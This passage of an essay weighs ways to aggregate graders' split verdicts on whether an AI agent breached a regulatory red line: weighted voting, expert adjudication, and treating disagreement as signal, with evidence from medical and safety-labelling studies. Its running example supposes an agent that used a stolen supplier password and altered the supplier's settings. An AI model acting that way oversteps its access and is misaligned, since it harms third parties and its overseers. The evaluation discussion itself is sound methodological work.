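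Another extension, the hierarchical version that Pullin and colleagues describe, helps with graders who have read only a few cases. It pulls each grader's estimated error rates towards the group average, and this pull weakens as the grader grades more cases. A new grader would start near the average weight instead of getting an extreme one after two or three logs.

The assumption of independent errors is harder to fix. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* includes a three-grader example in which a calculation that assumes independence gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1, even though it uses each grader's correct error rates.

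*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) addresses shared bias in panels of AI models. Such graders may all favour long answers, for instance, and the plain model can count that bias as agreement about the truth. CARE looks for several hidden influences on the scores, one of which is true quality. Across 12 benchmarks it reduced errors by up to 26.8 percent compared with existing methods.

The method still has to decide which of the hidden influences is the true one. Zhao and colleagues usually pick the one with the strongest effect across all graders, and suggest using a small set of human-rated cases when that might fail. It might well fail on a red-line panel, because if all seven graders tend to treat any use of a stolen password as serious damage, that tendency could be the strongest influence.

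### Where a regulator would get the weights

The graders' error rates have to come from earlier cases, because a single alleged breach is not enough to estimate them. With only the seven answers, the model fits perfectly if the agent crossed the line, the four graders who said yes always catch breaches, and the three who said no never do. It fits just as well if the agent did not cross the line, the four always raise false alarms, and the three never do. Both explanations have a likelihood of 1.

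Breaches should be rare, which makes sensitivity hard to measure. At a base rate of 10 percent, 100 earlier logs contain about ten breaches. A strict grader who caught eight would have an estimated sensitivity of 80 percent, but the true figure could plausibly lie between about 50 and 95 percent. In the 4 to 3 example, if the three strict graders catch 67 percent of breaches instead of 80, their no votes count for less and the probability of a breach rises from 19 to 52 percent, which changes the result.

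Chance alone is unlikely to make all three estimates too high at once, but a new kind of case could quite easily do so. If the earlier logs concerned agents that leaked data, and this one concerns an agent that changed a supplier's settings, all three strict graders may be worse at recognising the breach than their records suggest. Their weights would still be based on how well they judged data leaks.

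The earlier panels may also have answered a different question, if the drafters have since reworded the rule. Camilleri and Williams extend the model to graders who used different sets of labels, so that old answers such as "some damage" can still inform estimates for finer categories. Their method requires someone to specify how the old labels correspond to the new ones, which is easy when one category has been split in two but much harder when the meaning of "serious" has shifted.

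A regulator could avoid part of the problem by scripting an agent to break into a test network, mixing the resulting logs with harmless ones and counting how often each grader gets them right. The regulator knows what the agent did, so it doesn't need an algorithm to estimate error rates. It can also stage as many breaches as it likes, so the rarity of real ones is no longer a problem. But somebody still has to decide which of the staged incidents did serious damage, and graders would get a low weight for disagreeing with that person.

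Even well-measured weights could be challenged. To check them, the company would want the earlier logs, the graders' answers to them and the exact version of the model, but some of those logs may contain other companies' secrets. If the regulator keeps the logs confidential, the company has to trust that four yes votes are worth 10.4 points and that 11.8 were needed. It would be worse if a company lost on a minority of votes, because it would have an obvious grievance. If states nominate the graders, each weight also rates a government's nominee, and a government whose nominee scores badly will probably dispute the method.

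A verdict can also change when the regulator updates the weights. Suppose later cases lower the lenient graders' estimated false-alarm rate from 40 to 27 percent. The same seven answers to the same log would then give a 54 percent probability of a breach, and a company that the panel had cleared would be found in breach.

Including the disputed case in the estimates is also a problem, because the graders' answers to it then help determine their own weights. In the 20-log example, A ended up with a perfect record partly because the algorithm decided the one disputed log in A's favour. Graders who know that dissent can lower their weight may also start to vote as they expect their colleagues to.

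A regulator can answer the last few objections by calculating the weights without data from the case, fixing them before it opens, and publishing them. This seems to me the least a company could reasonably ask for, though the weights may still be based on earlier cases that do not resemble the new one.

### When graders disagree about what is safe

The Dawid-Skene model treats every disagreement as somebody's error. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested how this assumption affects safety judgments, using two sets of ratings from DICES, a dataset in which large groups of people judged the same material safe or unsafe. In the smaller set, 123 people each rated nearly all of the 350 items. In the larger set, 172 people each rated about 40 percent of the 990 items. Using both sets let Kohli check whether any problem came from missing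 ratings.

Kohli drew samples of 3, 5, 10 and 20 graders per item, ran the EM algorithm on them and compared the resulting probabilities with the shares of the full group who had answered safe and unsafe. As a baseline, Kohli also compared the raw shares in each sample with those of the full group.

The model gave one answer a probability above 99 percent for 92 percent of the items in the larger set and 98 percent in the smaller one. Its probabilities were further from the full group's shares than the raw counts were, at every sample size in both sets. With ten graders from the smaller set, they were about seven times as far away as the raw counts on one standard measure. The raw counts came closer as the samples grew, while the model's probabilities hardly improved on that measure.

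The estimated error rates help explain this. According to the model, graders recognised unsafe items 78 to 83 percent of the time but safe items only 50 to 61 percent of the time, which is close to chance. In Kohli's interpretation, the model treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence.

A calculation with similar rates shows how weak graders can produce near-certainty. Suppose 100 graders each have a sensitivity of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 45 percent, and the odds start out even. If 60 of them call an item unsafe, the model gives a probability of about 0.3 percent that it is. If ten more do, the probability rises above 99.9 percent.

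Defenders of the model can reasonably object that the test measures success by closeness to the raw shares, and Kohli states much of this objection. If each item really is either safe or unsafe, the probability that it is unsafe need not match the share of people who called it unsafe. A jury that votes 60 percent to convict does not establish a 60 percent chance that the defendant is guilty. On this view, the test penalises the model for estimating the truth rather than reproducing the vote. Kohli also tested only the simplest version of the model, on questions with two possible answers. Richer versions or questions with more answers might give different results, although the richer versions Kohli mentions still assume a single truth.

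For a red-line finding, I think the reply succeeds on the main point, because a regulator who must answer yes or no has little use for a procedure that reproduces the split. But the estimated error rates are still a problem. If the model estimates that graders recognise safe items about half the time, the graders may be careless or may be applying different standards of safety, and their answers alone can't show which. If their standards differ, the model's "true answer" only reflects the standard that best fits the pattern of votes, which nobody chose. It is safe to assume there is a single true answer about whether the agent used the supplier's password, but much more doubtful that there is one about whether nine hours without orders is serious damage.

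The near-certainty also limits a more modest use of the model, which is choosing cases for closer review. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the uncertainty in the Dawid-Skene probabilities to rank the verdicts of AI graders by their risk of being wrong, and a regulator could do the same. This would work in the 4 to 3 example, where a 19 percent probability of breach leaves obvious room for doubt. But on ratings like those in DICES, nearly every case would look settled, including those on which people were deeply divided.

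## The case for expert adjudication

Counting votes and weighting them both take the seven answers as they stand, without anyone going back to the log. That wastes information if the panel split because some graders missed something. If two of the three graders who said no overlooked the agent's use of the password, they would probably change their answers once someone pointed it out. In adjudication, a qualified reader looks for such oversights by studying the disputed case along with the graders' reasons.

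In adjudication, a good reason can outweigh a majority. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) describes a chest X-ray on which most of a panel saw no enlargement of the heart. The one radiologist who disagreed would have lost a vote, but measured the heart against the width of the chest, and the measurement convinced the others.

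A regulator's gain from expert adjudication depends on how accurately the expert decides the disputed cases. Take again seven independent graders who are each right 70 percent of the time. Sending their 4 to 3 splits to an expert who decides 85 percent of them correctly would raise overall accuracy from 87.4 to 92.3 percent, while an expert who decides 70 percent of them correctly would add nothing. Disputed cases tend to be hard, so an expert's record on ordinary cases may be a poor guide. The expert needs an advantage the graders lacked, such as better training, more time or a chance to read the arguments.

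### How the main designs work

The design that takes the least labour adds a third reader who breaks ties. Aubreville, Bertram and colleagues (2020) used it in *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* to label dividing cells in dogs' tumours. One pathologist labelled 39,868 cells, a second labelled the same cells without seeing the first labels, and a third settled the 1,268 disagreements. This prevents deadlock, and the third pathologist read only 3 percent of the cells. But a tie-breaker who sees no arguments adds no more information than a majority vote of three would, and gives the same result, because a third vote changes nothing when the first two agree.

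In a second design, a senior expert decides. This guards against gaps in the graders' knowledge. For instance, seven people who have never run an ordering service may not realise that the changed settings could also have corrupted the supplier's records. But the finding then depends on one person, and nobody corrects that person's mistakes or unusual views about what counts as serious.

Anonymous rounds reduce that dependence. In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, read each other's reasons without knowing who wrote them, and answer again. Duggan and colleagues used a similar procedure. Three radiologists first read each X-ray alone. If they disagreed, they took turns reading the others' labels and comments and adding a new label and comment. The order was randomized each round. After two rounds, a majority vote settled any remaining disagreements. Anonymity keeps readers from deferring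 to a famous colleague, and the random order keeps one person from always going first. Readers can also work at different times.

Live discussion is better at exposing misunderstandings, because people can ask each other questions. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded photographs of diabetic patients' eyes, then discussed every disagreement, partly online and partly live, until all three agreed. The specialists discovered that, for one condition, some of them had been counting fatty deposits within two disc diameters instead of the one disc diameter set by the protocol. A vote would have hidden this. But a confident or senior person can dominate a live discussion, and requiring full agreement puts pressure on anyone who holds out.

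The last design escalates a dispute in stages. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, which builds automated graders that imitate experts, produces its reference labels. Experts first label each item independently, using written standards. If they disagree, a senior expert decides. The team also looks for standards that repeatedly cause disagreement, since their wording is often unclear, and revises the wording. Disputes that persist because reasonable experts differ at a deep level, which Goldfarb and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism", go to a larger group of experts who follow the same guidelines. If that group cannot agree, it takes a majority vote.

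Escalation saves the larger group's time for disputes that nobody else could settle, and it stops one senior expert from imposing a personal view on a question where good experts differ. However, somebody has to decide whether a dispute comes from a mistake or from reasonable disagreement, and that choice determines who settles it. A team building a dataset can also improve a definition and relabel everything, but a regulator can't fairly redefine "serious damage" after a company's agent has acted, so new wording should apply only to later cases.

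Even this elaborate procedure can end in a vote. Goldfarb and colleagues concede that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have chosen different labels, and that giving each item only one label hides ambiguity that may matter.

### What medical studies found

Doctors have used adjudication for much longer than AI evaluators have. In the study by Krause and colleagues, the three specialists reached a consensus on 1,958 photographs through discussion. Each specialist working alone had caught between 74 and 82 percent of the cases that the consensus rated as moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of the three caught 88.1 percent, and the specialists identified the other 11.9 percent only through discussion.

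The same three specialists produced both the votes and the consensus, so these figures show how often they changed their minds but don't prove that the changes were right. Some indirect evidence suggests they were. When the researchers gave an AI model sharper images, in which tiny lesions are easier to see, its score against the consensus for mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984, where 1 is perfect. Its score against the majority vote rose by only about 1 percent. This difference would be expected if the specialists had noticed real lesions during discussion that their votes had missed, though the researchers had also tuned the model on grades that came from discussion.

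Krause and colleagues also looked at why a majority of three general eye doctors disagreed with the specialists' consensus. Missed lesions accounted for 36 percent of the 193 disagreements, and marks left by dust or the lens for 20 percent. In 16 percent, the doctors saw the lesion but disagreed about which of two kinds it was. More than half of the disagreements therefore came from missed lesions or misread image flaws, the kinds of error a second look can fix.

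Duggan and colleagues tested adjudication harder by having two separate panels judge the same 1,100 chest X-rays and checking whether discussion within each panel brought the two panels' judgments closer together. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between the panels under three rules.

| Finding | Majority vote | One yes is enough | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
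| Enlarged heart | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Cloudy area in the lung | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Nodule | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

Discussion helped a lot with fractures, which readers mostly disagreed about because some had overlooked them. Once one reader pointed out a broken rib, the others quickly accepted it. Counting a fracture as present if at least one reader reported it worked just as well, without discussion. For fluid in the lungs, readers usually disagreed about how much haziness should count, and the panels still agreed poorly after talking. Discussion made no real difference for cloudy areas or collapsed lungs, and agreement on nodules fell slightly.

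Within each panel, most disagreements disappeared within two rounds. But on one X-ray of a possible collapsed lung, the panels reached opposite conclusions after discussion. The members of a unanimous panel may simply have persuaded one another, so a regulator should occasionally give the same case to a second panel and compare the results.

In the 4 to 3 example, asking whether the agent used the password is like asking whether a patient has a fracture, and adjudication should settle it fairly reliably. Asking whether nine hours without orders is serious damage is like asking whether a patient has fluid in the lungs. The answer may depend on who the adjudicators are, especially if they also differ in their values.

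Adjudicators can also reject a minority view that was right. In British breast screening, two readers examine each scan, and arbitrators settle disagreements about whether to recall the woman for more tests. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with an AI system on past scans and had pairs of readers arbitrate. Of the women diagnosed with cancer over the following 39 months, 65.4 percent would have been recalled if one vote for recall had been enough, but arbitration reduced this to 49.2 percent. Among women without cancer, arbitration raised the share correctly not recalled from 88.2 to 96.8 percent.

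Arbitrators spared roughly 3,860 healthy women a needless recall, but they also cleared about 117 women who had cancer or later developed it. The AI system had flagged 93 of the women they wrongly cleared for recall. The arbitrators sometimes had good reason to overrule it, since in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the tumour's location, the system had marked the wrong place. But in 24 it had marked only the tumour. This trade-off may be good in screening, where a woman will be invited again in three years, but it could be bad for a red line if a missed breach leaves a dangerous agent running.

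### Adjudicating chatbots' medical errors

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) reports the closest recent test of adjudication on AI behaviour. The test used 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, divided into sections. The initial graders were medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers. They all agreed that 1,741 sections contained a claim. Of these, they unanimously found an error in only six and disagreed about 402.

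Cecil and Freedman then had an AI model, GPT-5, look for errors too. They sent 834 sections to adjudication:

- the 402 sections on which the first graders disagreed;
- 389 in which only the AI model saw an error;
- 35 in which a chatbot had been told to insert an error and nobody had found one;
- 8 in which the first graders saw an error and the AI model did not.

Two kinds of adjudicator reviewed all 834 sections. Medical experts relied on their training and judgment, while fact-checkers had to find published evidence. The medical experts found errors in 692 sections and none in 120, and disagreed with each other about 22. The fact-checkers found errors in 596 and none in 172, and disagreed with each other about 66.

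Measured against the medical experts' verdicts, a typical first grader caught only 21 percent of the errors. But when a first grader did report an error, the experts confirmed it 87 percent of the time. If seven graders each caught 21 percent of errors independently, a majority would flag just 4 percent of them, while at least one grader would flag 81 percent. An adjudicator who investigates every error that only one grader reports could therefore find most of the errors that a majority vote would miss.

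The adjudicators' verdicts are less reliable than these figures suggest. Each medical expert first judged a section alone, then read the comments of those who had reported an error, and could then revise that judgment. In 65 percent of judgments the expert saw an error at first, and in another 20 percent only after reading the comments. Experts who had at first seen no error changed their minds more than a third of the time. Some had presumably learned something from the comments, which is the purpose of adjudication, but others may have been persuaded by comments that were wrong.

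Two features of the procedure biased it towards finding errors. Graders wrote comments only when they thought there was an error, so the experts never read a case for the other side. An expert who saw an error at the first step was also counted as having found one even if they later changed their mind, so reading the comments could only increase the number of errors found. A red-line panel should have graders on both sides write their reasons, and should let the adjudicator change an answer in either direction.

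To see how much adjudicators agree, Cecil and Freedman had two medical experts review each of 114 sections. The experts agreed on 81 percent, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05 because they said "error" about 89 percent of the time, and two people who did so at random would agree on about 80 percent of sections. At least one expert saw no error in 24 sections, but both saw none in only two of those. The fact-checkers agreed on 67 percent of their 203 paired sections, which works out to an alpha of about 0.15.

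An alpha of 0.05 does not mean that the experts were guessing, because a high alpha is hard to reach in a pool made up almost entirely of suspected errors. The estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range from −0.12 to 0.27. Nobody adjudicated a random sample, on which the experts might have agreed much better. But a red-line adjudicator would also see mostly disputed cases. In about one section in five, the verdict depended on which of the two experts read it, and a company that lost such a case could reasonably ask for a second opinion.

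### Mistakes that nobody disputes

If a regulator sends only split decisions to adjudication, nobody reviews unanimous mistakes. Cecil and Freedman's figures suggest there can be many. Their medical experts found errors in 692 of 834 sections. Only the AI model had flagged 389 of the 834, and the human graders had passed all 389. Even if all the other 445 sections contained errors, at least 247 of the 389 did too, in the experts' view. Cecil and Freedman found something similar in an older dataset of medical answers, where adjudicators saw errors in 51 of 65 sections that the original graders had accepted and the AI model had flagged.

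Reviewing only disputes also makes graders look better than they are. Suppose two graders read a set of logs with 100 breaches, and each catches 80. If they err independently, both catch 64, only one of them catches another 32, and both miss 4. An adjudicator who settles the 32 disputes correctly brings the known total to 96, so each grader seems to have caught 83 percent. Now suppose each still catches 80, but they tend to miss the same breaches, so that both catch 75, they split on 10, and both miss 15. The known total is then 85, and each grader seems to have caught 94 percent. The graders' records look better the more their misses overlap, so a regulator who used those records to weight votes would be badly misled.

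Medical statisticians call this method discrepancy analysis, and the review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that experts typically advise against it because its estimates are biased. Some researchers now heed that warning. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* compared a new test for respiratory infections with another test and ran a third wherever the two disagreed. The third test agreed with the new one in 55 of 86 disputes. The researchers corrected no results on that basis, because the third test had its own flaws and they had run it only on disputed samples.

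One remedy is to also adjudicate some undisputed cases. In *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam*, senior graders reviewed every disputed eye photograph and a random 40 percent of all photographs. A random sample shows how often unanimous panels are wrong, but it is a slow way to find particular mistakes. If 1 percent of unanimous "no" verdicts are wrong, a regulator must review about 300 of them to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake.

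An AI grader can help pick out which cases experts should review again. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran an AI system alongside routine screening of 10,889 women in Scotland. It flagged 1,345 women whom the human readers had decided not to recall. Doctors looked at those scans again, usually for 30 seconds or less, recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 found by routine screening. Arbitrators had already missed four of the 11, and the other seven had never gone to arbitration, presumably because both readers had cleared them.

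A regulator could do the same by having an AI grader read every log that the panel unanimously cleared and sending the suspicious ones to an expert. It should also send the expert a random sample, because an AI grader misses some kinds of breach too. The sample should include unanimous findings of breach, since all seven graders can also wrongly find one. One of the two screening centres that Warren and colleagues studied already arbitrates every recall, including those on which both readers agree.

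### How closely experts in dangerous capabilities agree

Experts can agree far better than Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators did. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how far AI models would help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 conversations for how well the model had resisted mounting pressure, and 50 answers for how usable the dangerous content was. They worked independently and did not know which model they were scoring.

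Jin and colleagues measured agreement among experts with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is close to 1 when experts score each item nearly the same and most of the variation is between items. The ICC was 0.912 for resistance and 0.853 for dangerous content. When the experts gave verdicts instead of scores, their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was 0.71 and 0.68, respectively.

These experts may have agreed more because they were specialists, or because their task was easier. Their items came from the whole range of results, including clear cases, whereas Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators saw sections that had already raised a dispute or a suspicion. An ICC also tends to be high when items differ a lot. The result shows that experts can apply a detailed scoring guide consistently, but it is weaker evidence of how they would handle a 4 to 3 split.

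Even so, one of the three experts consistently gave lower marks, averaging 51 points out of 100 for resistance, against 62 and 63 from the others, and 36 for dangerous content, against 44 and 46. These marks mean the expert thought the models were easier to break but their answers were less dangerous, which looks more like a habit of giving low marks than a greater fear of AI. If a red line depended on a fixed score, appointing this expert alone would produce more findings of a breach for resistance and fewer for dangerous content.

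A regulator can reduce this problem by having all the experts score the same practice cases first and discuss where they differ. It can also ask for a verdict with reasons instead of a number.

### Deference and the choice of expert

People often defer to a senior colleague, and the colleague is sometimes wrong. Anonymous rounds help, as does having everyone write down an answer before discussion. If the panel must meet in person, the most junior member can speak first. The adjudicator can also defer too much, by siding with the graders who have the most impressive titles. A regulator can prevent this by removing names and vote totals from the file, leaving only the log and the arguments. The adjudicator should record a first opinion on the log alone, as Cecil and Freedman's medical experts did, so that others can see what the arguments changed.

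A regulator who wants a particular answer can get it more easily by choosing an expert who will probably give it. Suppose each qualified expert has a 40 percent chance of saying that the agent crossed the line. A regulator who quietly consults three of them has a 78 percent chance of finding at least one who says yes. A company that picks its own adjudicator can search for a no in the same way. Nobody has to lie, because the chosen expert may sincerely hold that view.

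The best protection is to set the rules for choosing the expert before anyone knows the case. The regulator could publish a list of qualified experts each year and draw one at random when a panel splits, excluding anyone with a stake in the company or the supplier. It might also let each side reject one name. The list can still be slanted, so several bodies should nominate people to it. Goldfarb and colleagues choose panels that span different professions and viewpoints, and use practice cases to test how carefully candidates reason, without requiring a particular answer.

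Disclosure lets outsiders check all this. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for how AI companies report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. When people grade the answers, a report should at least state their qualifications and any institutional affiliation, describe their instructions, say whether they knew whose answers they were grading, and say whether they agreed closely. For full credit it must also give:

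- the number of graders, in total and for each item;
- how the company recruited them;
- how they settled disagreements;
- a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, or a description of the disagreements if no statistic is suitable.

McCaslin and colleagues explain that a majority vote can suppress legitimate dissent, that a single decision-maker can have too much influence, and that recruitment can bias a panel. Companies may leave out details that would identify individual graders. The standard covers only what companies report, so a company could get full credit for thoroughly describing a poor procedure.

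*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets used to test AI systems on eye images. Most reports gave the graders' professions, but few gave a good account of their experience, and many described them only as "trained".

A red-line regulator would need to disclose more than STREAM asks for. It should state how many experts it approached before one agreed to decide the case and whether any of them had already given an opinion, and it should publish the adjudicator's reasons with secrets removed. In one of STREAM's model reports, graders who cannot agree after 15 minutes of discussion drop the question from the test. A regulator cannot drop the case, so it must set rules in advance for who decides if the experts still disagree and what happens to the agent in the meantime.

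## The case for treating disagreement as information

Voting, weighting and adjudication all replace seven answers with one, and defenders of the fourth position object to that. They argue that disagreements about harm, unlike random slips, vary systematically with the graders' experience or professional outlook. If so, the 4 to 3 split contains information about the case that a single yes discards. It may show, for example, that people who run small firms regard the agent's conduct as a serious harm and people who build AI systems do not.

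The argument can hold for one panel and fail for another. Three graders who skipped a page of the log produce the same vote count as three who read every line and think a day of lost orders is an ordinary business risk. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much of the disagreement in real panels is patterned, and on what the patterns correlate with.

### From CrowdTruth to "human label variation"

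The idea developed in work on medical texts. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, asked online workers how sentences related pairs of medical terms. One sentence reported that kidney patients who had received a certain drug showed signs of a disease. Some workers said the drug caused the disease, and others called the disease a side effect. Most experts could not tell which relation the sentence expressed either. Aroyo and Welty concluded that such sentences have no single correct label, and also claimed that all truth outside mathematics is relative.

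Their method, CrowdTruth, scores each possible answer by dividing its vote count by the square root of the sum of all the squared counts. For the seven graders, the divisor is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so "yes" scores 0.8 and "no" scores 0.6. The scores add up to more than 1 whenever the votes are split. Aroyo and Welty treat each score as the probability that a sentence expresses a given relation, and a sentence can express two relations at once. The scores cannot be probabilities here, because the agent cannot have both crossed the line and not crossed it.

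CrowdTruth also discards answers from workers it labels low-quality, meaning those who keep disagreeing with the crowd and agree with nobody else. Three dissenters who usually agree with each other would pass this test, but a lone grader with an unusual and carefully considered view might not.

Aroyo and Welty also reject the belief that detailed instructions improve labels. In their experience, instructions raise agreement by forcing people into choices they don't believe in. That is a good objection when the question is what a sentence means, which nobody has the authority to settle, but the drafters of a red line can decide what "serious damage" means. Aroyo and Welty's warning about experts applies more directly. Medical experts often marked a relation that the sentence did not express, because they knew it to be true. A security specialist who knows where stolen passwords usually lead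 could read damage into a log in the same way.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gave the idea its current name, human label variation, and a narrower scope. The term means plausible variation in people's answers, which may arise because a case is ambiguous, a grader is unsure or several answers are right. Plank separates this from errors such as lapses of attention, and accepts that a single truth makes sense for questions like whether a picture contains a bird. She recommends releasing each grader's answers along with information about the graders, but concedes that researchers have largely overlooked the problem of telling errors from real variation.

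Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published at seven venues between 2020 and 2025 and call it a fallacy to treat disagreement as noise. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) is more cautious. It divides labelling errors into those caused by a hard case, by a grader's lasting tendencies, and by temporary conditions such as tiredness. It also offers a way to check whether a set of labels better fits one shared truth or several individual truths. A regulator could use this check on a large archive of past judgments, though not on a single log.

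Graders' tendencies seem to persist. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that graders differed in how often they chose each label and in which other graders they agreed with, so the disagreement did not come only from ambiguous items. But the graders were judging how two sentences relate, not whether something was harmful.

### Patterns in judgments of chatbot safety

The best-known evidence about harm comes from DICES, which researchers still use. Kohli tested the Dawid-Skene method on it this year. The smaller of its two sets, described in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), contains 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers recruited 123 American graders of varied age and ethnicity, then removed 19 for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. The other 104 each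 rated all 350 conversations. They rated the chatbot's answer safe just over 60 percent of the time and unsafe 33 percent of the time, and were unsure in the rest.

Groups differed in how much their members agreed with one another, but the ranking depended on the measure. On one measure, Latino graders agreed significantly more than other groups. On two others, white graders agreed most and multiracial graders least. None of these results shows that the groups gave different answers, because two groups could differ in internal agreement and still both lean towards "safe".

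The gap between experts and the crowd is easier to interpret. A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority in 34 percent of conversations. Only the expert label was "unsafe" in 30 percent (about 105 conversations), and only the crowd's was in 4 percent (about 14). Either the experts applied a stricter standard or the crowd missed violations that experts are trained to spot. Depending on which group was right, a regulator who followed the crowd would have missed about 105 breaches, or one who followed the experts would have made about 105 false findings. Aroyo and colleagues say that separating sincere differences from error needs more work.

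Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, tested more directly whether judgments follow experience. They asked 100 people about their backgrounds and values and had them rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI system was. People who had seen more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones.

These effects were real but small. The graders' traits explained 2.3 percent of the variance in ratings, or 6.9 percent when the model included combinations of traits. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3 percent. Li and colleagues point out that their design limits how much traits can explain, because most of the variation lies between requests. Even so, a regulator who knew only the seven graders' backgrounds could not predict their votes with much confidence, and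 should not assume that the three who said no represent a particular section of the public.

### Three psychiatrists who could not agree

Professional outlook may matter more than background. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses, 90 from each of four models, to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists first practised together for 90 minutes with a detailed scoring guide. Each then rated every response alone on eight five-point scales, without knowing which model had written it.

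The table gives each scale's intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist's rating and for the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings. Researchers commonly call a correlation below 0.40 poor.

| What the psychiatrists rated | One psychiatrist | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
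| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

Jafari and colleagues found wide disagreement on the most dangerous subjects. Ratings differed from their mean by an average of 0.598 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for those that might support self-harm. The average was slightly higher, at 0.602, for responses that might reinforce hallucinations, and lowest, at 0.461, for those about attention deficit disorder.

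Random slips cannot explain the ratings for boundaries, which measure how clearly a response states the AI's limits. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Expert A gave 170 responses a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. Because the two experts used almost separate parts of the scale, agreement was worse than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203.

In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. Expert A first checked whether a response could hurt someone, and was satisfied on boundaries if it was not presented as therapy and suggested professional help. Expert B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and considered a safe but cold response a failure. Expert C stressed that nobody knows a user's culture or circumstances, and gave high marks for boundaries only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI, not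 a professional.

Jafari and colleagues therefore doubt that adjudication would help. The psychiatrists had already practised together, and more discussion might only have produced conformity. They understood the instructions but differed in their clinical philosophy, so to agree, somebody would have had to give up a defensible view. Discussion can uncover a right answer only if there is one, and as Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings would produce a standard that none of them actually holds.

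This is the best evidence for the fourth position, because it traces disagreement about harm to reasons that the graders could state and defend. But only one psychiatrist represents each outlook, and the psychiatrists explained their ratings only after making them, which leaves room for rationalisation. None of them rated a response twice, so nobody knows how consistent each was. The low correlations may also exaggerate the conflict, if the four modern chatbots gave such similar answers that items varied little. On most subjects, ratings were only about half a point from their mean.

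The dispute over boundaries may also be easier to settle than Jafari and colleagues suggest. It was largely about whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI. A regulator can write that requirement into a rule or leave it out, and either choice would remove most of the disagreement on later cases. The regulator would still be siding with one clinical philosophy, but would do so openly and in advance, whereas averaging produces a compromise that nobody chose.

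### Where offence becomes hatred

Graders may agree on what happened but disagree on where to put the threshold for a red line. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for this in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three graders had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on nearly half of the training posts. In a separate test set, they disagreed on 950 posts. On 405 of those (42.6 percent), they were divided only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

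Muhumuza and colleagues regard this as a sign that graders set different thresholds for hatred. The 42.6 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. In the other 57.4 percent, at least one grader called the post normal while another did not, so disputes over whether a post did any harm were more common. Offensive posts caused the most disagreement, but "offensive" is the middle category, so a grader can depart from it in either direction. The study's statistical test shows that disagreement rates differed between the categories, but not that 42.6 percent is more than one would expect.

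The words that graders highlighted to justify their labels are better evidence. In 58.2 percent of pairs that split between "hate speech" and "offensive", the words both graders highlighted made up at least half of all the words either had highlighted. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels, so their disagreement probably didn't arise because one of them had missed the offending phrase.

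Even when graders highlight the same words, one of them may have misread the post. For example, two people can highlight the same slur when only one of them recognises it as a quotation. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that with three graders per post, a 2 to 1 split may mean only that one person misread it. Misreading could also explain a 4 to 3 split among seven graders, though three people are less likely than one to make the same mistake independently.

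### What the methods yield for the seven graders

The simplest method is the soft label, which for this log is 57 percent yes and 43 percent no. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from a list of each grader's answer, which here would also show which four graders said yes and which three said no.

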